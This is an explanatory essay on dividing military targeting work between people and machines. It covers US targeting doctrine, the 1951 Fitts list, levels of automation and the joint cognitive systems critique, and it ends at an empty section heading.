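# Fitts Lists and Joint Cognitive Systems: Two Ways to Divide Military Targeting Between People and Machines

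## Targeting tasks and the question of who should do them

Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. People and AI systems now share much of this work. Suppose a drone's camera records a long vehicle under trees at the edge of a village, and an analyst suspects it is a mobile missile launcher. A person or a machine must notice the vehicle, identify it, follow it if it drives off, work out who is nearby, choose a weapon, check the law, give the order and assess the damage. A force that buys AI systems has to decide which of these tasks to give them and which to leave to people.

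Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which go to machines. The problem is decades older than today's AI, and the two main schools of thought disagree on whether anyone can sensibly divide the tasks at all. Readers need to know what the tasks are to follow that dispute. The United States publishes its targeting procedures, so they make a convenient example.

### The six steps of a strike

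The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), doctrine for all the US services, divides the execution of a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps are part of a longer planning cycle, which starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of what the attacks achieved.

Finding begins with a detection. The vehicle near the village is then only an "emerging target", which means it deserves a closer look. The staff may pursue it at once, pass it to slower planning, keep watching or discard it. If it proves to be protected by law, they can add it to the no-strike list. To fix the target, they point more sensors at it, confirm what it is, locate it precisely enough for a weapon and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. Tracking means watching it until they know the effect of the attack. If they lose it, they have to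 fix it again, and perhaps find it again first.

The fourth step, also called "target", includes most of the decisions. Operations staff check that the launcher fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, make sure that friendly forces are out of the way and obtain approval. This can take a long time, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff let the staff begin it during the earlier steps. In the engage step, the order goes to an aircraft or a battery, whose crew must receive and understand it, and identification continues throughout the attack. Assessment then establishes whether the weapon hit and roughly what it did. A confirmed miss may lead to a second strike.

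The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely heavily on surveillance, while the target and engage steps rely on labor, forces and decision-making. This difference gives a first hint of where machines might fit. But an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete all six steps by itself, with much less coordination and a shorter approval process, so steps that a scheme assigns to different parties can end up being done in one cockpit.

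The Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine since this 2018 text and expects AI to play a larger part in choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report that the Russian news site Life.ru relayed in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026).

### The Army's cycle and the people in it

The U.S. Army's field manual *Army Targeting* (2023) has a shorter sequence: decide, detect, deliver, assess. The main difference is that it starts before anyone has seen a target.

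In the decide function, the staff settle in advance which enemy losses would hurt the enemy's plans and help their own (the high-payoff target list), how good a sighting must be to count as a target (the target selection standards), and how and when to attack each type (the attack guidance matrix). In one of the manual's examples, a report on an enemy artillery battery must locate it within 150 meters for cannon to fire at it, but within one kilometer is enough for attack aircraft. Each type of target also has a "dwell time", the period it normally stays in one place, and a report older than that needs fresh confirmation even if the source is reliable. For a launcher that can drive away, this rule alone may determine whether it counts as a target. Software could easily apply such a rule, but choosing the dwell time is harder because it depends on what the staff believe about the enemy's habits.

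Detection is the search for the targets on the list. Delivery covers the attack and the last decisions before it. Assessment covers the damage, the weapon's performance and whether to strike again.

C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College counted 26 roles in the manual and, in *Fighting with Data* (2026), reduced them to a handful that handle most of the process. The commander sets the guidance and has final approval. An intelligence officer analyzes the threat and, with a collection manager, directs the search. An operations officer fits the strikes into the wider plan and orders units to carry them out. The fire support coordinator, who is the senior artillery commander, runs the working group that drafts the lists and standards. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises throughout, and a plans officer or an assessment group collects the results for the next round. The Army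 also employs targeting officers, technical specialists who keep the process moving and look after its digital systems.

How long these people have depends on the kind of target. Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, which the staff know to exist and have prepared to attack. Some have a set time of attack. Others are "on call", meaning that the plan is ready and the staff wait for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which the staff identified too late for the plan or did not expect at all. The launcher is an on-call target if the intelligence staff predicted launchers in the area and prepared for one. If nobody expected it, it is a target of opportunity, and the staff may have minutes for work that can take weeks or months at higher headquarters.

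Dynamic targets also come without clear priorities or weapons set aside for them, as Pfaff points out, and the enemy can move out of range or find cover while the staff settle these questions. The case for automation is probably strongest here, but so is the case for worrying about it, because the people who would check the machine's work also have little time.

### What has to be settled before anyone fires

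Four checks stand between a detection and an attack, and outsiders often run them together.

Positive identification is the finding that the object is what the staff think it is. It can rest on a visual match, electronic emissions, systems that tell friend from foe, or other physical signs. In the example, it establishes only that the object is a launcher. There may still be reasons not to attack it at that moment.

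The collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property. Part of it is a calculation of how far the warhead's effects reach and which houses stand within that distance. The commander then has to weigh the expected harm against the expected military advantage, which the calculation does not measure. The law of armed conflict prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to that advantage.

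Legal review assesses whether an attack is permissible. The U.S. Army separates this from checking the intelligence. "Vetting" tests whether the information about a target is accurate and explicitly excludes the law of war and the rules of engagement. "Validation" covers these and the commander's objectives. Targeting staff present the case for validation in consultation with the lawyer, who advises but does not give the order.

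Approval authority over targets belongs to the commander, who may delegate it or keep it. Some targets need approval from a higher level of command, for instance when an attack would have political consequences or pose a high risk to civilians.

Some of this work depends on perception and some on judgment of context. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King that helps separate the two. A puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle, has a right answer, and more data usually brings one closer to it. A mystery involves things like intent, deception and shifting priorities, and more data may not resolve it. Whether the launcher's crew parked beside the village to shield themselves or broke down there is a mystery. The distinction applies to the strike roughly as follows.

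| Task | Army function | Who leads | What it mostly turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set priorities and standards | Decide | Commander, on the staff's advice | Judgment |
| Find and track | Detect | Intelligence officer and collection manager | Perception |
| Fix and positively identify | Detect | Intelligence officer and collection manager | Perception, plus judgment if the enemy uses decoys |
| Estimate collateral damage | Deliver | Targeting staff | Calculation, plus judgment about who is present |
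| Validate and review legally | Deliver | Operations and targeting staff, with the lawyer | Judgment |
| Approve | Deliver | Commander or delegate | Judgment |
| Engage | Deliver | Operations officer and the firing unit | Perception of any late change, then judgment of what it means |
| Assess | Assess | Intelligence officer | Perception of physical damage, judgment of what the enemy can still do |

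Few rows are pure. Even "find" depends on an earlier judgment about what is worth looking for.

### Software that advises and weapons that choose

One of the two main forms machines take in this process is the decision-support system, software that detects, ranks or recommends but formally leaves the decision to a person. An example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported targeting software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of such systems. They take in and organize many kinds of data, generate insights suited to each user, let users build their own displays, automate steps that follow a decision, share a common picture and connect directly to existing systems. Automating the steps after a decision goes beyond advice when the software writes the order and sends it to the firing unit, even though a person made the choice.

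Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco open with a March 2026 statement by the American admiral Brad Cooper that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI can reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds. Both claims can be true, but making a final decision after two days of staff work is a different task from making one after a few seconds of computation. Much of the disagreement over function allocation is about that difference.

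The Department of Defense's 2012 policy defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists). States have not agreed on a definition in international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department reissued its policy as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

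A commentary at Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. The person's role in using those weapons therefore depends on rules, which a commander or a government can change much faster than they can change a machine.

### Two ways to frame the choice

The older way goes back to the American psychologist Paul Fitts, whose 1951 list set out what people do better than machines and vice versa. A planner who follows it breaks the strike into tasks and assigns each one to whichever does it better, a person or a machine.

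The rival school treats people and machines as one joint cognitive system, asks how they work together, and judges the system by how well it keeps control of its situation. Its members hold that when a machine takes over one task, the tasks around it change. They call the belief that those tasks stay the same the substitution myth.

If software finds the launcher, the analyst who used to search the images now checks alerts, which takes a different skill and may be duller. In the Fitts view, the planner has moved a task to the better performer, while in the joint cognitive systems view the planner has also created a new task, and nobody has yet asked who is good at it. One person can hold both views. Pfaff assigns pattern matching to AI and judgment to people, much as Fitts might have done, and in the same passage describes the arrangement as a system whose understanding comes from its parts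 working together.

Five kinds of evidence bear on the choice, and they differ in what they can detect. In head-to-head trials, the most controlled kind, a researcher gives a person and a machine the same task and compares their scores. These trials suit Fitts's question because they isolate the task from the rest of the job, but for the same reason they can't show how the rest of the job is affected. Experiments on people and machines working together can show this, though they usually use a simplified task. Records of systems in service come from real operations but describe whole organizations. If a headquarters strikes more targets in a day than it used to, the cause could be the software, a more practiced staff or a looser approval rule.

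Investigations of failures tend to favor the joint view. Investigators reconstruct how people, software and procedures contributed to a bad outcome, and very often find trouble in the links between them, but strikes in which the division of labor worked are seldom investigated. Arguments about autonomy and responsibility are separate from measurements of performance. Even if a machine beat every officer at every task in the table, it would still be an open question who is responsible for the strike if the vehicle by the village turned out to be a well-drilling rig.

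## The Fitts list: giving each task to the better performer

The practice of dividing work by comparing people with machines goes back to a plan for research on air traffic control. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body, paid a group of psychologists to work out what it needed to know about the people in a future control system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) presented the plan. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University directed and edited the work, but ten psychologists shared the authorship, and more than 25 other specialists contributed or suggested changes. The group wrote its first draft over ten days in August 1950.

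The psychologists could not recommend research without some idea of what people would do in the future system. They saw four possibilities. Machines might run everything, with or without people monitoring them. People might perform a few critical functions in a mostly automatic system, or stay in control with help from better displays and computers. To choose among these, the group looked for general answers about what people and machines each do better, and arrived at 11 statements.

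| People appear to surpass present-day machines in | Present-day machines appear to surpass people in |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
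| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant when it matters | Reasoning deductively, which includes computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Handling highly complex operations, meaning many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Later writers often call this MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou (2011) trace the acronym to 1970 in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

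The evidence behind the entries was uneven, and the psychologists admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. For detection, they had measurements showing that the eye can pick up the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. For speed, they cited a 1947 experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see the instrument panel. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin leveling the aircraft, and an automatic pilot would have reacted much sooner.

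They had no such measurement for judgment. Fitts explained it largely as memory: an experienced controller who meets a new kind of emergency recalls similar cases and draws on them. The summary at the front of the report even lists "memory" where the chapter lists judgment. But a commander who weighs destroying a launcher against the lives of the family in the next house can't settle the matter by recalling similar cases, and the 1951 list has no separate entry for this kind of decision.

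### What the psychologists warned about

The column headings are worded cautiously because Fitts did not think anyone could foresee what machines would later be able to do. The other warnings concern people and go well beyond the list.

Fitts was most emphatic about monitoring. People who have little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. If the automatic system then fails, they can take over intelligently only if they understood the air traffic at that moment and for a short time before. Fitts therefore wanted machines to monitor people, reversing the usual arrangement. Equipment should, for instance, make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The equivalent in targeting would be an officer who does the active work and software that blocks an order to strike a protected site, instead of an officer who watches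 software pick targets.

Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that commissioned the report, expected readers to dispute this point and wrote in the foreword that experiments could settle it. The authors allowed that a person might be the more dependable monitor in special cases.

Unused skills also decay. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some ability to fly by hand, and then needs special training for emergencies. The group found a related problem in the control centers it visited, although nobody had automated the assistants' task there. A new type of flight progress board kept assistants from seeing what the controller was doing, so they could no longer help much or learn the controller's job by watching. The government might have to open schools to teach what assistants used to learn at work.

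The psychologists were less sure about overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters where, according to informed opinion, human switchboard operators would have put at least some calls through. The psychologists suspected that people might cope better than machines under such stress, but they called the generalization highly problematical.

Researchers later called such problems "ironies of automation", because automation leaves its operators with harder work or less ability to do it. De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report had identified several of them decades earlier and seldom gets the credit. They are right about the report, but the list itself is still flawed, because comparing an autopilot with a pilot task by task doesn't account for the skill that the pilot will later lose.

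### Jordan's paradox and Fitts's second thoughts

In 1963 a critic named Jordan accepted that the facts in every existing version of the list were correct but still rejected the comparison. He argued that to compare a person with a machine on a task, a planner has to describe the task in terms that fit both, which in practice means describing it as a machine's function. But once a task is described exactly, an engineer can in principle build a machine that does it better than a person. So the machine is the better performer wherever the comparison is possible, and a planner who follows the comparison consistently designs people out of the system. Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, and that a good design combines the flexibility of people with the consistency of machines so that each makes up for what the other lacks.

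Fitts had seen the same difficulty a year earlier. He wrote in 1962 that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and someone should then be able to build a device that performs it as well or better. Failure to build the device would show only that psychologists did not yet understand the function. In the same text, Fitts said the 1951 effort had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list" and called it "trivial and somewhat misleading".

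De Winter and Dodou, who report both episodes, consider the paradox a fallacy. The human column of the 1951 list contained exactly those abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning, so the comparison did not require describing people in mechanical terms. This is a good answer to the charge that Fitts ignored what is distinctive about people, but a weaker one to the prediction that people will lose their place, because it assumes that engineers need an exact description of a task before they can automate it. Machine-learning systems learn many tasks from examples, without such a description, so Jordan's conclusion could turn out right even where his reasoning does not apply.

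### From two columns to levels and stages

Another complaint was that the list gives each task entirely to the person or entirely to the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, whose operators share the work with a computer in many ways. Their scale of ten levels of automation became the standard alternative. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reprints a later version, which runs roughly as follows.

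| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests a single option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterward |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
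| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

On this scale, a targeting decision-support system belongs at levels 2 to 4, or at level 5 if it also sends out the order once an officer agrees. At level 6, an officer who fails to object because they are busy with something else has in effect consented. A government that promises to leave every final decision to a person rules out level 6 and above, but it can keep that promise whether the officer compares a dozen plans or approves the only one on the screen.

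*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment published in *Ergonomics*, presented the middle levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they know what is going on and can step in. It thus proposed a design remedy for the problem raised in the 1951 warning about taking over without a picture of the situation.

A single automation level for a whole system is still crude. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages and gave each its own level: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the suspected launcher by the village, software might collect and sort the drone's images at level 7, suggest one weapon at level 4 and leave the firing to a crew at level 1. Two forces could both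 describe their systems as "human in control" but use different levels of automation at every stage except the last.

Like the rival school, Parasuraman and colleagues said that automation changes people's work, but they still allocated functions and took more care in deciding how much to automate at each stage.

### Cummings's version: how uncertain is the task?

Cummings reports that the levels are often criticized for focusing on who has authority and offering little on how people and machines might help each other. Cummings's alternative starts from the kind of thinking a task requires. It takes the three types of behavior that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished and adds expertise as a fourth.

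Skill-based behavior is highly practiced and nearly automatic, like holding an aircraft steady on its course. The pilot notices when the aircraft deviates from its intended state and corrects it. Machines do this better because people struggle to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes and need about half a second to react. Rule-based behavior means following a procedure, for example when an engine warning light comes on. A machine will carry out the steps more consistently than any pilot, but someone or something first has to recognize which procedure applies. Knowledge-based behavior is needed when no procedure fits. After birds disabled both engines of a US Airways jet in 2009, the captain had to judge whether the aircraft could reach an airport, and he chose to land on the Hudson River. Expertise comes from using knowledge under widely varying conditions. A pilot with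 thousands of uneventful hours has less expertise than one who has dealt with many failures in the same number of hours.

Cummings regards skills as the best candidates for automation and rules as possible ones. In knowledge-based work, machines can organize and filter the data, and experts can use a machine as a teammate. Unlike a longer Fitts list, this scheme accounts for uncertainty. Even a simple skill is a poor candidate for automation if the sensors are unreliable. Tracking a truck on an empty road in daylight is a skill in this scheme, but tracking it through a town full of similar trucks, with an enemy who puts out decoys, is knowledge-based work. Both tasks have the same name in the targeting manual, so a planner who permanently assigned "track" to either people or machines would get one of them wrong.

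The example of the ditched jet supports cooperation more than separation. While the captain made the decision, the aircraft's automatic controls held the best glide speed and pitch, which pilots find difficult by hand. Cummings also cites an experiment in which one operator directed several robots in a search task. Results were up to 50 percent better when the operator could coach the automation than when the automation ran alone.

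Her article's remarks on what computers cannot see date from 2014 and have little value now. Its questions about sensors and uncertainty remain more useful because they don't depend on any particular machine.

### Is the list a good theory?

Engineers kept using the original list despite these refinements. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which practitioners still used the list or its variants more than any other technique for allocating functions. As recently as January 2026, Odunlade, in *Designing for Humans*, applied it to the design of products for manufacture. Cummings attributes the list's persistence to engineers' training and attitudes. Most have little training in human behavior and want clear rules, which the two-column list provides, and many regard the operator as a disturbance that a good design would remove.

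De Winter and Dodou think the list has lasted because it is a good scientific theory. They treat it as a way to explain or predict how designers divide work, not as an instruction to designers. They judge it by six criteria from cognitive science: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalizability.

Nobody disputes that the list is simple and easy to interpret. It also does reasonably well on explanation, because its statements are consistent with one another and came out of the psychology of the time, though many poor theories would also meet those two criteria.

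The theory's plausibility is harder to defend. De Winter and Dodou give its central assumption as "if the machine surpasses the human, the function must be automated". But a headquarters that is short of analysts may install software that reads images worse than an analyst does, because otherwise nobody would read them. De Winter and Dodou count cost as part of performance, along with precision, power and speed, so the rule can account for some of these cases. But "surpasses" then begins to cover almost any reason a designer might have for automating a task, and the theory predicts very little.

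The list does better as a description of existing systems. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly do the routine work while people handle diagnosis and planning. However, if practitioners used the list as widely as the 1997 review suggests, they presumably designed some of these systems with it in mind, so the match may partly reflect the list's influence.

The defense looks weakest on generalizability. De Winter and Dodou concede that some of the 11 statements may no longer hold, and rely instead on the broader claim that people still keep track of the bigger picture. The rule survives if entries can switch columns whenever a machine improves, but then it is hard to imagine a result that would refute the theory. De Winter and Dodou make much the same criticism of the joint cognitive systems school, whose theories they find "relatively immune to scientific scrutiny". The list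 is probably better understood as a record of what engineers believed about machines at one date, with a rule for acting on such beliefs.

Beliefs about which tasks people and machines do better have changed since 1951. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering master's students to vote on each of the 11 statements, and put the same questions to 2,948 people in 103 countries online. The respondents thought that machines had overtaken people in detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities in which the 1951 list rated people higher. The study collected opinions and did not test any machines. A student who has used a search engine may rate its memory highly without considering whether it recalls the relevant fact at the right moment, which is what the 1951 statement was about. But designers act on beliefs like these,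 so the change makes a large difference to targeting.

### The list applied to a strike

Taken literally, the 1951 list would give people the job of finding the launcher, because it rates them better than machines at seeing and at recognizing patterns. The table below applies the list to the steps of the targeting cycle, with the Army's "decide" function at the start. The last column uses the same rule but moves the three entries that the 2015 respondents moved.

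| Step | With the 1951 entries | With detection, perception and long-term memory moved to machines |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to look for | People, by judgment | People, by judgment |
| Find | People notice faint signs and patterns | Machines |
| Fix | People recognize the vehicle, machines compute its position | Machines, with people reasoning about possible decoys |
| Track | Machines do the routine following, people recognize the vehicle if it reappears | Machines |
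| Target | Machines calculate weapon effects, people judge the law and the expected harm and give approval | The same |
| Engage | Machines guide the weapon, people improvise if the scene changes | The same |
| Assess | People recognize damage and infer what the enemy can still do | Machines recognize damage, people infer what the enemy can still do |

In the last column, machines perceive and people judge the context, which is the division that armed forces and their advisers usually recommend. It applies Fitts's rule of giving each task to the better performer, but departs from his list. Most of the changes are in the steps that rely on surveillance. The "target" step, which involves legal and moral decisions, is unchanged because the respondents left judgment with people.

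Checking the machines' alerts is a new job, and the kind of work that Fitts thought people do badly. The table has no row for it because the planner started from a list of steps that existed before the machines arrived.

Recent papers still divide the work this way. In *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024) assign the mission and high-level decisions to people, and real-time data processing, reconnaissance, navigation and similar jobs to autonomous systems. They propose this framework on the basis of a literature review. Begum and Aqlan (2025) reviewed the research more systematically in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*. They mapped 149 papers and analyzed 17 closely, sorting them into five themes: integration and coordination, trust and cooperation, approaches to allocation, design frameworks and human safety. They also say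 that people understand context, while machines process vast amounts of data but struggle to interpret it.

The newer idea is that the division need not stay fixed. Begum and Aqlan describe a software manager that moves tasks between person and machine as the person's workload changes, and a method that does so using models of workload and trust. The designers tested both in simulation. An older framework for military command combines stages with levels, heavily automating the gathering and analysis of information but only moderately automating decisions. Begum and Aqlan recommend future research on how a team's makeup affects its results under a given allocation. A planner would want to know that before choosing an allocation, so the fact that 17 papers largely agree on the division is weaker support than it may seem.

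### Being better at a task and being the right one to do it

The list is also limited because the report left out costs, even though Fitts supposed that for any fixed budget, one combination of people and machines probably works best. Without costs, the list compares only absolute advantage, meaning who is better at a task. Economists would ask about comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up less of other work by doing the task.

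An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A headquarters has one analyst and one machine, and each can screen images for vehicles or review the context of a possible target, which means finding out who lives nearby and what else the vehicle might be.

| Invented figures | Screenings per hour | Context reviews per hour | Screenings given up for one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 | 6 | 10 |
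| Machine | 6,000 | 12 | 500 |

The machine is faster at both screening and reviewing, but the analyst should still do the reviewing. In the time each takes to do one review, the analyst could screen 10 images and the machine could screen 500. Suppose the headquarters needs six reviews an hour. A planner who looked only at absolute advantage would give the machine both tasks. It would spend half an hour on the reviews and screen 3,000 images in the other half. Having the analyst screen as well would raise the total to only 3,060. If the analyst does the six reviews instead, the machine can screen for the whole hour and get through 6,000 images.

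This result gives people a place even beside a machine that outperforms them at everything, but only if the machine's time is scarce. If only 1,200 images arrive each hour, the machine screens them in 12 minutes and could complete nine reviews in the remaining 48 without giving up any screening. The analyst then no longer has an advantage, even though neither the analyst nor the machine has changed speed.

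The same thing happens if the headquarters can add machines. A review then takes either five minutes of machine time or ten minutes of the analyst's time, so the machine is cheaper unless an hour of machine time costs more than two hours of the analyst's. Software on shared servers will often cost far less than that. Machine time could still be scarce in a unit that has lost its connection to a data center, or on a drone with a small processor. Comparative advantage gives a reason to keep the analyst on reviews in those places, but it can't support a general rule that people should be the ones to judge context.

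Both calculations also count wrong reviews the same as correct ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the analyst overlooks civilians in one review out of 20 and the machine in one out of four. Counting only correct reviews still favors the machine, which completes nine an hour while the analyst completes fewer than six. But that count treats a wrong review as one that nobody did, although it may lead to an attack on a house with a family in it, and no number of extra screenings makes up for that. In six reviews the analyst would make 0.3 such errors on average and the machine 1.5. A planner who cared about those errors would assign the reviews to the analyst even if machine time were free. If the error rates were reversed, the same reasoning would assign them to the machine, even in a headquarters that was short of machines.

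## Joint cognitive systems: why critics say tasks cannot be parcelled out

An analyst's speed and accuracy in context reviews may depend on who screened the images, though the analyst in the invented headquarters completed six reviews an hour either way. Someone who has spent the morning looking through pictures of a district knows which farms keep trucks and which roads are usually empty, and uses that knowledge in a review. If a machine does the screening, the analyst starts each review knowing less, and may finish only four an hour, or finish six and make more mistakes.

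Critics of function allocation accept that machines do many tasks better than people. But they argue that once a machine takes over one task, the figures the planner used to compare people and machines on the other tasks no longer hold.

### From the performer to the whole system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods first set out the alternative in a 1983 article, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999). They observed that traditional research on people and machines worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. They proposed studying cognitive functions, such as planning or noticing that a plan has gone wrong, in the person and the machine taken together.

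The name "cognitive systems engineering" has caused some confusion. *engineering cognitive systems* (2017) quotes a blog post in which Hollnagel says it could mean ordinary systems engineering from a cognitive point of view, or engineering the cognitive system itself, including both people and machines. Hollnagel and Woods had meant the joint system from the start.

Such a system does well if it keeps control of its situation. For a headquarters hunting the launcher, control means knowing roughly where the launcher is, being able to strike or hold fire, and noticing in time when its picture of the situation is wrong. The analyst's and the software's hit rates matter only as far as they contribute to this control.

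Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems* uses two tests to decide what belongs to such a system: whether something matters to the system's control of the situation, and whether the system can control it. The drone passes both tests, so it is part of the system. The launcher's crew matters a great deal, but the headquarters can't control it, so the crew is part of the surroundings. The right boundary also depends on what is being studied, and would be wider for an army corps than for one room of analysts.

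The best-known case study of such a system is Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), about US Navy sailors who navigate a ship close to land. Sailors on deck take the bearings of landmarks and report them by telephone. A recorder writes them down, and a plotter draws each one as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross. Following Hutchins, Pfaff says that this computation is not in any one sailor's head, because the crew relies on charts and instruments as well as on what each sailor knows.

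The crew's division of labor was not fixed, either. When the gyrocompass failed as the ship entered harbor, the sailors had to correct the bearings by hand. After dozens of bearings, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic that nobody had planned.

Philosophers dispute how literally to take the idea that a system thinks. In a thought experiment by John Searle, a man in a room who can't read Chinese uses a rule book to give correct answers in Chinese. On Pfaff's account, Hutchins held that the man does not know Chinese but the room does, while Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt replied that a system can produce knowledge but only people can have it. A planner does not need to settle this, because the quality of an estimate depends either way on how the people, instruments and records are connected. The dispute matters more to a court trying to establish who knew that the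 vehicle was a well-drilling rig.

### The argument against substitution

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) used this outlook to attack the Fitts list. They targeted the "substitution myth", a term that de Winter and Dodou trace to a 1997 publication by Nadine Sarter and colleagues.

A planner who assigns tasks by the columns of a Fitts list has to assume that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, which Dekker and Woods call a false idea. People may well be bad at finding one vehicle in 6,000 images, but only under particular conditions, with a certain screen, certain training and an hour to do it.

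Critics also argue that giving a task to a machine does more than remove a human weakness. Dekker wrote in a later book that it "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often ones that nobody anticipated. When software searches the images, the analyst no longer misses launchers out of fatigue and can compare sightings across a whole province, but may stop noticing the kinds of vehicles that the software never flags.

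Dekker and Woods regard these effects as qualitative. People adapt their skills and routines to the new tool, so a count of who does what before and after it arrives leaves out the main change.

Dividing work between people and software also creates the new work of coordinating them. Someone has to tell the software what to look for, notice when those instructions are out of date, work out why it has stopped raising alerts and take over when it fails. Like checking alerts, these tasks are missing from any list compiled beforehand. Dekker and Woods conclude that developers should stop asking who does what and ask instead how to make people and machines work together.

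The premises are truer of some tasks than others. An office that replaces its printed tables of blast distances with a calculator probably works much as it did before. Automating the search for targets changes a lot, because much of the later work starts from what the search finds. How far the effects spread has to be measured case by case, and using the word "myth" rather prejudges the result.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion that tasks cannot be parcelled out is too strong. A planner could allocate the tasks, see which new ones appear and allocate those too. The critics can reply that some of the new tasks consist of the person and the machine dealing with each other, so it makes no sense to assign them to either one alone. That is a good reason to do more than allocate tasks, but not to stop allocating them, since a force that buys search software has already allocated the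 searching.

De Winter and Dodou answer these critics as they answered Jordan, by saying that the list emphasizes abilities that only people had. But a planner can value human judgment and still wrongly assume that the job of judging stays the same when software selects what people judge.

### Ironies of automation and the un-Fitts list

Much of this reasoning goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) explain in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that an irony, in Bainbridge's sense, is a solution that increases the problem. They think the idea also applies to training, procedures and design.

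Bainbridge saw two ironies in designers' attempts to remove operators they consider unreliable. The designers' own errors can become a major source of trouble once the machine is running, and the operator still has to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. In Fitts's scheme people keep the tasks they do best, but Bainbridge thought they can end up with an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks and little support for doing them.

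In targeting, the most important task that automation leaves to people is supervision. The 1951 report had already warned that people monitor badly, but Bainbridge pointed out a difficulty that would remain even if they never got bored. The machine is there because it does the job better than a person, so the person can't check each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An officer who receives a launcher's location, computed by software from three intelligence sources, can notice if it falls in a lake but has no time to recompute it.

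Pfaff reports that John Zerilli and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop monitoring it, and that systems that fail more often are typically safer. People may well become less attentive, but a less reliable system is not necessarily safer. Suppose that one program makes one error in 100 recommendations and a complacent officer catches half of its errors, while another program makes ten errors in 100 and a watchful officer catches nine of them. The watchful officer lets through one error per 100 recommendations, twice as many as the complacent officer, and would have to catch more than 95 percent of errors to do better.

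The critics have also written their own list. The "un-Fitts list" in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002) pairs each limit or strength with the help one party needs from the other. Its entries are roughly as follows:

| Machines are limited because | So they need people to | People are strong because | Yet they create machines to |
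|---|---|---|---|
| They have little sense of context beyond their built-in categories | Keep them aligned to the context | They are highly sensitive to context | Help them stay informed of events |
| They recognize change only within those categories | Stabilize them when the world changes | They readily recognize changes and anomalies | Align and repair what they perceive |
| They adapt little, and only toward set goals | Repair their categories | They adapt well as their goals require | Bring about changes as situations shift |
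| They have no awareness that their model of the world is part of that world | Keep the model in line with reality | They know that their own model is part of the world | Keep putting their models into practice |

The "need" columns are new. The other two columns still compare people with machines in general, with people ahead in every row, and will become outdated for the same reason the 1951 list did. Machine-learning systems already pick up some context that no programmer wrote a category for. But if a program learned what launchers look like before the enemy began disguising them as fuel trucks, someone has to find out about the disguise and get the program corrected, however good its perception is.

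### Why the ten levels came under attack

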